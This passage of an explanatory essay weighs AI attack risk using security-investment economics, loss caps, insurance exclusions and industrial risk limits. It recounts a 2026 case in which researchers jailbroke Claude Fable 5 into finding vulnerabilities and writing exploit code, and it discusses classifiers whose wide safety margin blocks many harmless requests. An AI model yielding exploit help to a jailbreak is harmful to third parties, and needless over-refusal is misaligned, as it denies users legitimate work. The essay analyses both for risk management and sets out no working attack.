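| Light: stops 60% of fraud, loses 0.2% of honest orders | $14,000 | $5,970 | about $20,000 |
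| Strict: stops 95% of fraud, loses 2% of honest orders | $1,750 | $59,700 | about $61,500 |

The strict check nearly eliminates fraud but leaves the shop worse off than no check at all. McKenzie points out that the right level of checking depends on the profit margin. A software company that makes $90 on each $100 order loses only $10 when a thief gets a copy. Even the light check would lose money for that company, because it would prevent $3,000 of fraud but turn away honest customers worth about $17,900 in profit.

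The same reasoning applies to a filter on the email assistant, which harms the business whenever it blocks a real customer's message. But card fraud is an unusually easy risk to accept. UK Finance counted about 3.8 million cases in 2025, with an average loss of £158, so a bank can measure its losses and see within months whether a new check works. Companies have no comparable record of attacks on AI agents.

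### When to stop spending on defence

A business should keep spending on defence until the next dollar saves less than a dollar of expected harm. Suppose the email company has an expected harm of $40,000 a year, and every $5,000 it spends on defence halves the remaining harm (these figures are again invented). The first $5,000 saves $20,000, the second saves $10,000, and the third saves $5,000, which only covers its cost. A fourth would save $2,500, so the company should not spend it, even though $5,000 of expected harm remains.

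Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, turned this rule into a model. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds with no further spending, and let L be the loss from a success multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks. The expected harm is then vL. If the company spends z, the chance of success falls to S(z, v), and the total cost of harm and defence together is

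S(z, v) × L + z.

The total is lowest where a small change in z no longer alters it. Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives

−(∂S/∂z) × L = 1.

The left side is the expected harm that one more dollar prevents, so this is the stopping rule again. The rule gives the best amount to spend because Gordon and Loeb assume that each dollar prevents less harm than the one before.

In the halving example, S(z, v) = v × e^(−z/k), where k is about $7,200. The rule then gives

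z = k × ln(vL/k),

or about $12,400 if the company can buy defence in any quantity. The remaining expected harm is equal to k, about $7,200. To compare spending with the original harm, write r for k/(vL). The best spending is a share r × ln(1/r) of the expected harm, and this expression is never larger than 1/e, or about 37%. It reaches that maximum when r is itself 1/e. A very effective defence has a small r, and the company needs little of it. A weak defence has a large r, and the company gets too little for its money to buy much.

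Gordon and Loeb proved the 37% limit for this kind of curve and for another in which the chance of success falls as a power of spending. They also found that a business shouldn't always spend the most on its most vulnerable systems, because protecting them can cost too much. If nearly every adaptive attack on an assistant succeeds and adding another filter barely helps, the company may be better off removing one of the assistant's abilities.

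The limit doesn't hold for every defence. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) reports that Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the limit to a large class of curves. But in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson found a curve that meets all the original assumptions and for which the best investment is close to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed a technical condition on the curve's smoothness, the share came arbitrarily close to 100%. His examples describe defences that can remove a threat completely at a fixed price. Suppose a $39,000 redesign would eliminate all $40,000 of expected harm, and spending part of that money would reduce the harm almost in proportion. Each dollar then saves slightly more than a dollar until the work is nearly finished, so the company should pay for almost all of it. A permission setting that makes an action impossible may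 be closer to this case than to the halving curve.

The original model also assumes that spending doesn't change how often people attack. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) added an attacker who weighs costs and gains, and found that a defender might reasonably spend as much as the whole potential loss. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) still calls the Gordon–Loeb model a standard reference in the field. The model's stopping rule deserves that status, but the 37% figure is much less reliable because it depends on the shape of a curve that nobody has measured for defences against prompt injection.

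### Where the rule fails

The stopping rule does not account for the risk of ruin. A company following it would reject a defence that cost $250,000 a year and eliminated a 2% annual chance of losing $10 million, because the expected loss is only $200,000 a year. A company with $5 million in reserves might still sensibly buy the defence. Gordon and Loeb exclude this case. They assume a firm that cares only about average outcomes, and they state that this assumption becomes unrealistic for catastrophic losses.

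The rule also needs probabilities that the company may not have. In the previous section, errors of a factor of three in each of three inputs left the expected harm anywhere between $1,500 and $1.1 million. On the halving curve, the best spending would then be between nothing and about $36,000. The company can calculate even this range only if it knows the curve. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, which aims to make the model practical, acknowledges that there is no absolute procedure for finding out how much the next investment will achieve.

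A company that follows the rule counts only its own losses. If successful attacks on the assistant also expose clients to $60,000 of expected harm a year, the best spending for the company and its clients combined is about $19,000, but the company still spends only $12,400. McKenzie acknowledges that businesses can put other people at risk in this way, and he sees a role for regulation when they do.

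### Capping the worst loss

A company that can't estimate the chance of a successful attack can still limit how much it loses to one. Suppose an agent can spend at most $2,000 a day and someone checks its transactions every three days. The agent can then lose no more than $6,000 before the company has a chance to stop it. This limit holds even if every attack succeeds, but the total possible loss grows with the number of agents. If the company runs 50 of them on the same model and one technique defeats them all, it could lose up to $300,000.

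Permissions limit what an agent can reach. In the guidance that Help Net Security describes, Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, give the most weight to "default-deny", in which ordinary software refuses every use of a tool unless a rule permits it. They also want an agent to see only the records that its user could open, and they place this check before the records reach the model. AWS sells products in this area, but the advice agrees with that of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

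Spending limits and reversible actions reduce the loss from whatever the rules still allow. An agent can move files to a recycle folder instead of deleting them, or schedule a payment for the next day. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend backups that the agent's own credentials can't reach, and "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent automatically when it crosses a threshold. They advise companies to record at least 30 days of an agent's normal behaviour before tuning the alarms for abnormal behaviour. Even the riskiest agents run during that period, when the company has little protection besides the spending limits.

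Human approval works best for a small number of large actions. Rittenhouse and Johnson would send every high-impact action to a person, however confident the model is, and let low-impact ones run unattended. But most testers in the Claude Code study approved a dangerous command, so a company shouldn't rely on approval to stop every harmful action. The person approving a payment should at least see the recipient and amount in the bank's software, not just in the agent's description.

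Total losses from UK card fraud fell by 11% between 2018 and 2025, even though the number of cases rose by 44%. UK Finance credits one-time passcodes and similar checks with reducing the average loss, although criminals often trick people into revealing the codes. These defences would have appeared to be failing if a company had judged them only by the number of successful frauds.

A company can cap financial losses more easily than it can cap the disclosure of confidential material. A bank may be able to recall a payment, but disclosure can't be undone once a stranger has read a client list. The company therefore has to limit how much confidential material the agent can read in one session.

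### Three deployments

Suppose a company puts a chatbot without tools on its website to answer questions from its published help pages. Attackers may succeed often, but they can only make it produce text. The company can accept the remaining risk if the chatbot has no access to private information, including in its standing instructions, if no other software acts on its answers automatically, and if the company can afford the consequences of bad answers. For example, if 1,000 customers a year receive a wrong answer and each costs $20 to put right (invented figures), the company pays $20,000 a year, which it can compare with the cost of staff to answer the same questions. A jailbroken chatbot must also not put strangers at risk by giving dangerous help that people couldn't easily get elsewhere. A company that rents a powerful general model has to rely largely on the model's developer to prevent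 this.

**An assistant that reads outside email and can send messages** has all three parts of the lethal trifecta if it can also read private files, and it breaks Meta's Rule of Two unless someone supervises it. The email company can accept the risk only if it could survive the most damaging message the assistant could send without approval. Software outside the model would have to restrict each session to one client's files and hold any message to an unfamiliar address until a person approved it. The company would also need a record of everything the assistant sent. It would have to tell its clients that an AI system reads their correspondence, because they would suffer some of the harm.

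If those conditions hold, the company can go back to comparing expected values. Suppose the assistant saves $150,000 a year in staff time, the remaining expected harm is $7,200, and the defences cost $12,400 plus $30,000 in delays and approvals. The company is then about $100,000 better off, and it would still come out ahead if the expected harm were ten times its estimate. If the assistant could instead leak every client's files at once, an expected gain of $100,000 would be a poor reason to run it.

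**An agent that can move money** offers an attacker more than the other two do, and the attacker doesn't need a buyer for stolen documents, so the company should expect more attempts and assume that some will succeed. It can accept the remaining risk if it could easily pay the most that all its agents together could lose before anyone intervenes. The bank or payment system should enforce the limits on transfers, and the agent must not be able to raise them or add a new recipient by itself. With a limit of $5,000 a day per agent and a check every weekday morning, 20 agents could lose up to $300,000 between Friday's check and Monday's. A company that can't afford that should lower the limit or switch the agents off at weekends.

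The company's worst loss also depends on the method of payment. According to the EBA, customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers in Europe in 2024, mainly because scammers had tricked them into making the transfers themselves. Card owners usually get their money back. A bank might well treat a payment from a deceived agent as one that the customer authorised, so the company should not count on a refund in its calculation.

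### What insurers will cover

Insurance would let a company exchange an uncertain loss for a fixed premium, but many insurers are trying to keep AI risks out of their ordinary policies. In January 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, one of them removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury attributable to generative AI. The definition in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* includes any trained system that can create content or responses, and therefore nearly every language model.

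Insurers have taken up the wording quickly. In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quoted Alana McMullin, a lawyer who had seen a growing number of insurers ask state regulators for permission to use three of the ISO exclusions. Her firm, Lathrop GPM, reports that some insurers have gone further, with "absolute" exclusions that remove all cover if the use or development of AI is involved. These requests don't show how many policies contain an exclusion, so it's hard to say how much cover companies have lost.

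The email company might still have some insurance coverage. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and property damage, whereas a leaked client file is more likely to fall under a cyber or professional errors policy. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, argues that several existing types of policy may cover losses involving AI, including cyber policies for privacy claims and business interruption. The company would need to check whether its cyber policy covers a case where its assistant, using valid credentials, sends the data to a thief.

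Fenwick compares the change with the history of "silent cyber". Insurers found that old policies might cover computer attacks that nobody had priced, so they excluded those attacks and later sold separate cyber policies. Specialised AI cover is starting to appear in the same way. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla started selling insurance through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. But Fenwick finds that insurers more often exclude AI risks than offer to cover them.

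An outsider can't tell from an exclusion how large the insurer thinks the risk is. The insurer may expect frequent losses, or it may have too few past claims to make an estimate. It may also know the average but fear that the claims will all arrive together. In Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos* (2026), Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter observes that everyone is using the same few models, so their failures can be correlated. Suppose an insurer covered the 100,000 companies in the earlier illustration, each with a 0.1% chance of a successful attack per year, for $1 million each. If the failures were independent, it would pay about $100 million a year. If a single technique caused them all, it would pay nothing in most years and $100 billion in the year the technique appeared.

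Prices would be more informative than exclusions, but few prices for AI cover are public. A premium also covers the insurer's expenses, its profit, and the reserves it holds against a bad year. If an insurer quoted the email company $60,000 for a risk the company had estimated at $40,000, the company could infer little more than that the insurer's own estimate was probably below $60,000. A policy that pays at most $1 million reveals even less about the chance of a $10 million loss. The maximum protects the insurer in the same way that limiting an agent's spending protects a company.

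Some companies are trying to make the risk easier to measure. AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents with requirements for areas such as security, reliability and data protection. Independent auditors check whether an agent meets them, and AIUC links the result to insurance. According to Latent Space, AIUC is a partner of Gray Swan, whose tests could give underwriters evidence about how an agent responds to attack. Those tests have the same limits as all red teaming, but an underwriter who compares the results of many similar tests with later claims could learn which results predict losses.

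A certificate can also weaken the incentive to improve security further. Kanai and Matsuura modeled a planned Japanese scheme that rates companies' security from three to five stars. In their simulations, large subsidies for earning three stars made companies less likely to seek four, because they could meet the minimum requirement cheaply and stop there. An insurer could counter this by charging less for agents with tighter caps on their worst loss. It can verify these caps more easily than a low attack success rate.

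## What level of risk is acceptable when others bear the harm

Insurance, permissions and spending limits protect the company that runs an AI system, but they do little for a stranger harmed by someone using a jailbroken model. The stranger has no contract with the company and no influence over its defences, so the level of risk the company accepts for itself is a poor guide to how much the stranger should have to bear.

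Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of helping someone do $10 billion of damage to strangers, and that the developer would then lose $500 million in compensation and sales. The expected harm to strangers is $100 million a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $5 million. A safeguard that halves the chance would cost $20 million a year. It would prevent $50 million of expected harm but save the developer only $2.5 million, so a developer that buys only safeguards that save it money would not buy this one.

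The developer may bear only a small share of the losses from an attack because victims never learn that the attacker used its model, because a court holds only the attacker responsible, or because the damage exceeds everything the developer owns.

Strangers can benefit from a model too. If it finds a flaw in widely used software and someone fixes it, everyone who runs the software is safer, but the model's developer earns only the price of a few requests. A regulator that counts the harms to strangers but ignores these benefits can therefore set a limit that is too strict.

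### Limits in aviation and industrial safety

Regulators in other fields have set numerical limits on the risks that companies may impose on the public. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

| Risk | Limit |
|---|---|
| Each possible catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems | about 1 in a billion per flight hour |
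| Death of a worker, highest tolerable risk (HSE) | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| Death of a member of the public, highest tolerable risk (HSE) | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Death of any individual, broadly acceptable risk (HSE) | 1 in a million per year |
| An accident at one industrial site that kills 50 or more people, highest tolerable risk (HSE) | 1 in 5,000 per year |

The HSE tolerates ten times as much risk for workers as for the public. Workers earn a living from the dangerous activity and have some control over it. When a risk falls between the tolerable and broadly acceptable limits, the operator has to keep reducing it until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is stricter than the stopping rule for a business, because the operator may have to spend two or three pounds to prevent one pound of harm.

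In their guidance, regulators derive the aviation limit from the historical accident rate. There was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assume that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures, so each may occur at no more than a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

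The units matter when comparing these limits. If every such failure killed everyone aboard, a person who flew 100 hours a year would have a risk of death of 100 × 100 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 100,000 a year. That is ten times the one in a million that the HSE considers broadly acceptable, although a limit of one in a billion sounds far stricter.

### Why these limits fit attacks less well

Such limits work best for random faults. An engineer can estimate how often a pump will fail from the records of thousands of similar pumps. But attackers move to whichever part of a system is weakest, as in the earlier example of the two mailboxes, so the past rate of successful attacks is a poor guide to the future rate.

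Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure doesn't directly apply to the two problems that most resemble attacks on a language model, which are mistakes in software design and deliberate electronic interference. Nobody can measure such small failure rates for software design mistakes, so regulators require a more rigorous development process for software whose failure would be more dangerous. Europe's rules for large aircraft cover deliberate interference in a separate requirement, under which manufacturers must identify, assess and reduce security risks but don't have to meet a numerical limit.

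A limit on each individual's risk can also miss a rare disaster that kills many people at once. Suppose a model gives terrorists a 1% chance each year of killing 1,000 people in a country of 60 million. The expected number of deaths is ten a year, so the average person's risk is one in six million, well below the HSE's broadly acceptable level. But a 1% chance is 50 times the highest annual chance the HSE would tolerate for an accident at one site that killed 50 people. A limit for AI models would need to cover the size of the worst event as well as the average risk, because one universal jailbreak can help many attackers.

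### What developers and the EU now require

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, mostly base their limits on what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, describes the usual procedure in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A developer names the most serious risks and defines a capability threshold for each, such as the ability to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. It then tests whether a model has reached the threshold, and adds safeguards if the model could enable serious harm without them.

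The developer still has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and the frameworks rarely specify what probability of failure would be too high. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm but doesn't set a maximum probability.

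The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of developers by a campaigning organisation, praised Anthropic's safety framework as comparatively detailed and noted its commitments to outside audits. But it urged the company to replace the framework's qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and to reverse a change in version 3.0 that had weakened its commitments to pause.

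The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes somewhat further. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, developers should estimate both the probability and the severity of each major risk. They can express the estimate in numbers, with a word such as "moderate", or in a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact".

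Developers then compare the model with risk tiers they have defined themselves, mainly in terms of capabilities. They have to allow a safety margin for errors in their assessment, and they may proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The code therefore requires developers to explain their judgement but does not specify how much risk is too much. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, published a sample framework, based mainly on this chapter, for a hypothetical developer. It contains placeholder sections as well as example wording, so a developer that starts from it still has to make many of the decisions itself.

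### The case for numerical thresholds

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that developers should also define risk thresholds, which directly set how much risk is too much. For example, a threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage.

One argument for risk thresholds over capability thresholds is that they are more principled, because they concern the harm that people want to avoid. A capability threshold always implies some view about acceptable risk but leaves that view unstated. Two developers can set the same capability threshold and accept very different chances of disaster, depending on how good they think their safeguards need to be.

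The main objection, which Koessler and colleagues accept, is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There are few past cases, and attackers respond to defences. A precise figure could make a guess look like a measurement, and a developer that wanted to release a model could choose assumptions that produced a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve.

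An invented example shows both the use and the weakness of this approach. Suppose a government decides that a model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion. Analysts expect 20 skilled groups to try to jailbreak the model, and they think that any group that succeeds has a 5% chance of carrying out such an attack with its help. If q is each group's chance of breaking the safeguards within the year, the added risk is about

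20 × q × 5% = q,

so q can be at most 0.1%. By the rule of three, confirming this would take about 3,000 comparable groups, each trying for a year and failing. Nobody can run that test. The limit also depends heavily on the 5%, which is only an opinion. If the true figure were 50%, q would have to be ten times smaller.

The calculation is still useful because it shows that a few weeks of red teaming without a successful attack is far less testing than the government's limit requires. A developer could respond by giving the model only to customers whose identity it has checked, to reduce the number of groups that can attempt an attack. Without a number, the developer might call the same testing "sufficient", and nobody could show that it was wrong.

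Someone also has to set the number, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) also treated the acceptable balance of risks and benefits as unsettled, and said that settling it would take public discussion. A year later the US government had to decide about a particular model with no agreed limit of either kind.

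### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with what Anthropic called the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. In the month before the release, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards.

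Anthropic reported that its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total red teaming Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It said at launch that someone would probably find one eventually. It therefore aimed to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find, keep other jailbreaks narrow, and detect attacks that got through. It kept customers' data for 30 days to help detect those attacks.

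Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that Anthropic privately shared the research paper with Katie Moussouris, a security expert who created Microsoft's programme for rewarding people who report flaws, and asked for her assessment before the government acted.

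On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models.

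The government's reasons are harder to set out because its letter gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials explained some of their complaints to the news site Axios, and The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* summarised the Axios report. The officials accused Anthropic of releasing Fable 5 without waiting for a new government clearinghouse that could have approved it, although the executive order behind the clearinghouse reportedly made this oversight voluntary. One official said Anthropic had known a jailbreak could occur.

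Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 gave the government grounds for concern. The company says the model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards keep those abilities from the public. Within three days of its release, the government had a report of a way around the safeguards. Officials could not immediately tell whether the technique would also unlock more dangerous abilities. A suspension would be reversible, unlike a successful attack on a power grid or a bank.

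The Decoder interpreted the complaints as a possible demand for models that nobody can hack, though no official quoted in its article makes that demand in those words. If the government required guardrails that nobody could circumvent, no frontier developer could comply, since testers have found ways around the safeguards of nearly every model they have seriously attacked. Anthropic also objected to a weaker standard, arguing that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, new releases by all frontier developers would essentially stop.

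Anthropic's main defence was that the technique had given the researchers nothing new. It tested less capable models and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. In the second test, it reported that all eight models it named, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. These results, which are the company's own, are good evidence that the answers in the Amazon report were not especially dangerous, but they don't show what else the technique might have produced against harder targets. Anthropic's defence depends more on its claim that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos than on the comparison with other models.

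Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris was among the signatories (Fortune, 2026). iTnews counted 42 signatures, and SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* later reported more than 100. The letter argued that the models are good, but not uniquely good, at finding flaws. It also warned that the controls deprived defenders of the best tools while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

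The signatories' expertise gives the letter weight, though many of them work for security and technology companies that may themselves want access to the models. Their argument is also limited because, even if attackers will have equally capable open models within a few months, defenders might use that time to fix flaws. Whether a restriction is worthwhile then depends on whether defenders can find the flaws without the restricted model. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also judged the jailbreak minor at most, but admitted knowing very little about the specifics.

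Anthropic worked with the government to train a new safety classifier against the reported technique, and says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The announcement doesn't specify whether the 99% is per attempt or per target after repeated attempts, and the figure covers one known technique, not adaptive attacks. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

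The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic still described complete resistance to jailbreaks as probably impossible, so the government accepted some residual risk by letting the model return, but it didn't publish how much. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models' capabilities but decided not to release it publicly. Developers' customers and the people at risk therefore can't see whether the government now has a threshold for acceptable risk.

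FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks gives Anthropic's claims some independent support. The search spent $14,200 on Fable 5 without finding one, so the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding one above that amount. FAR.AI published the result four weeks after the model's return, so it may reflect the new classifier and doesn't establish how strong the safeguards were in June. The search also failed against GPT-5.6 Sol, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that someone has since used a universal jailbreak to get that model to help with cyberattacks.

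### The safety margin and its cost

Much of the dispute was about what Anthropic's classifiers were meant to block. Anthropic divides requests related to computer security into four groups. It prohibits the most dangerous, such as requests to write ransomware. Fable 5 also blocks high-risk requests until Anthropic has better ways to verify users, although these include legitimate work by professionals whom companies hire to break into their systems. Low-risk requests, such as requests to find flaws that other available tools can already find, mostly help defenders. The last group is benign work such as debugging.

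A classifier can't sort requests perfectly, and a dangerous request may look like a low-risk one. Anthropic therefore sets the classifier to block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe, including many that are probably harmless. It calls this zone of blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only answers that Anthropic considered low-risk anyway. Anthropic says that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June was minor in this way, including Amazon's. A wide margin makes the average jailbreak less dangerous, but it also increases the number of harmless answers that count as jailbreaks. With a narrower margin, Fable 5 might have been allowed to find the flaws described in the Amazon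 report, which would have left less of a jailbreak to report.

A wider safety margin blocks more requests from honest users. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are dangerous. A narrow margin misses five of the 100 and blocks 2,000 harmless requests, while a wide one misses one and blocks 20,000. The wide margin stops four more dangerous requests but blocks 18,000 more harmless ones, or 4,500 for each additional dangerous request stopped. If each wrongly blocked request costs a user $1 in lost time, the wide margin is worthwhile only if a dangerous request that gets through does more than $4,500 of expected harm. That may well be true of a model that can attack infrastructure, but the wide margin would not be worthwhile for a chatbot that answers questions about cooking.

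Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so users get a weaker model's answer instead of none. Even so, many users complained at launch that the safeguards were too broad. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* judged Fable 5's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, the classifier that ended the suspension flags harmless requests more often during everyday coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but gave no rate, so outsiders can't work out how many more harmless requests the new classifier flags because of the government's concern.

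Anthropic can narrow a safety margin again once it knows more. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a change that led the biology classifier to block many fewer harmless requests than at launch. Blocking security requests can also harm third parties, because attackers can still exploit a flaw that a defender fails to find.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

The dispute also showed that developers and governments had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It grades a jailbreak on four axes:

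| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes an attacker further beyond the tools he already has |
| Breadth | The same technique works for more kinds of target or attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes less effort and less skill with language models |
| Discoverability | An attacker can obtain the technique more easily |

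Assessors add the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level, for example if the developer has no quick fix or if the technique is more dangerous when combined with another, but they can't lower it.

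The first two axes grade the possible consequences, and the other two grade how easily someone could use the technique. None of them gives a probability. Discoverability affects how many people might obtain a jailbreak, but a government can't tell from a score of 2 whether to expect five attackers or 500, or how often they would succeed.

Adding the scores could in principle approximate expected harm. If one point on any axis always meant, say, three times as much harm or three times as many attacks, adding points would be equivalent to multiplying those factors. Anthropic describes the levels as logarithmic "in spirit", but its draft doesn't tie a point to a fixed factor. The total is therefore useful for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but much less useful for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also covers only reported jailbreaks, so it can't show how likely an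 undiscovered one is.

The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on when it happens. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would now score zero for capability gain because every scanner detects the flaw. SecurityBrief UK also noted that the baseline changes over time.

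If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would probably have scored zero for capability gain, and so CJS-0 overall. An official who doubted those tests, or who thought the technique could achieve more than the report showed, would have given it a higher score. The scale would have helped the two sides see where they disagreed, but they would still have needed evidence that both trusted. The rule that nobody may lower a score doesn't help if the developer chooses the initial score. AI Frontiers criticises developers for contesting the severity of jailbreaks that outsiders report and for setting their own timetables for fixes.

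In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group with Anthropic among its founding members, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes it as an attempt to set a common method for judging jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though nobody has confirmed that one came from the other.

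The forum's version scores each of four similar components from zero to three. It groups capability gain and scope under "severity", and ease of deployment and discovery under "likelihood", though the likelihood scores are grades rather than probabilities. Capability gain sets a maximum rating as well as a minimum, so an easy and widely known technique can't get a high rating if it gives an attacker little new capability. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, so it's too early to judge how many developers will adopt it.

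Both schemes score a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, so they can understate the risk to third parties. Suppose ten developers release models with the same dangerous ability, and all ten can be jailbroken. Once the first few jailbreaks are widely available, each of the others adds almost nothing and can score zero, but the public still faces the harm that all ten make possible. The forum warns that a score of zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless. A limit on the total risk to the public would have to include the harm from jailbreaks that score zero.
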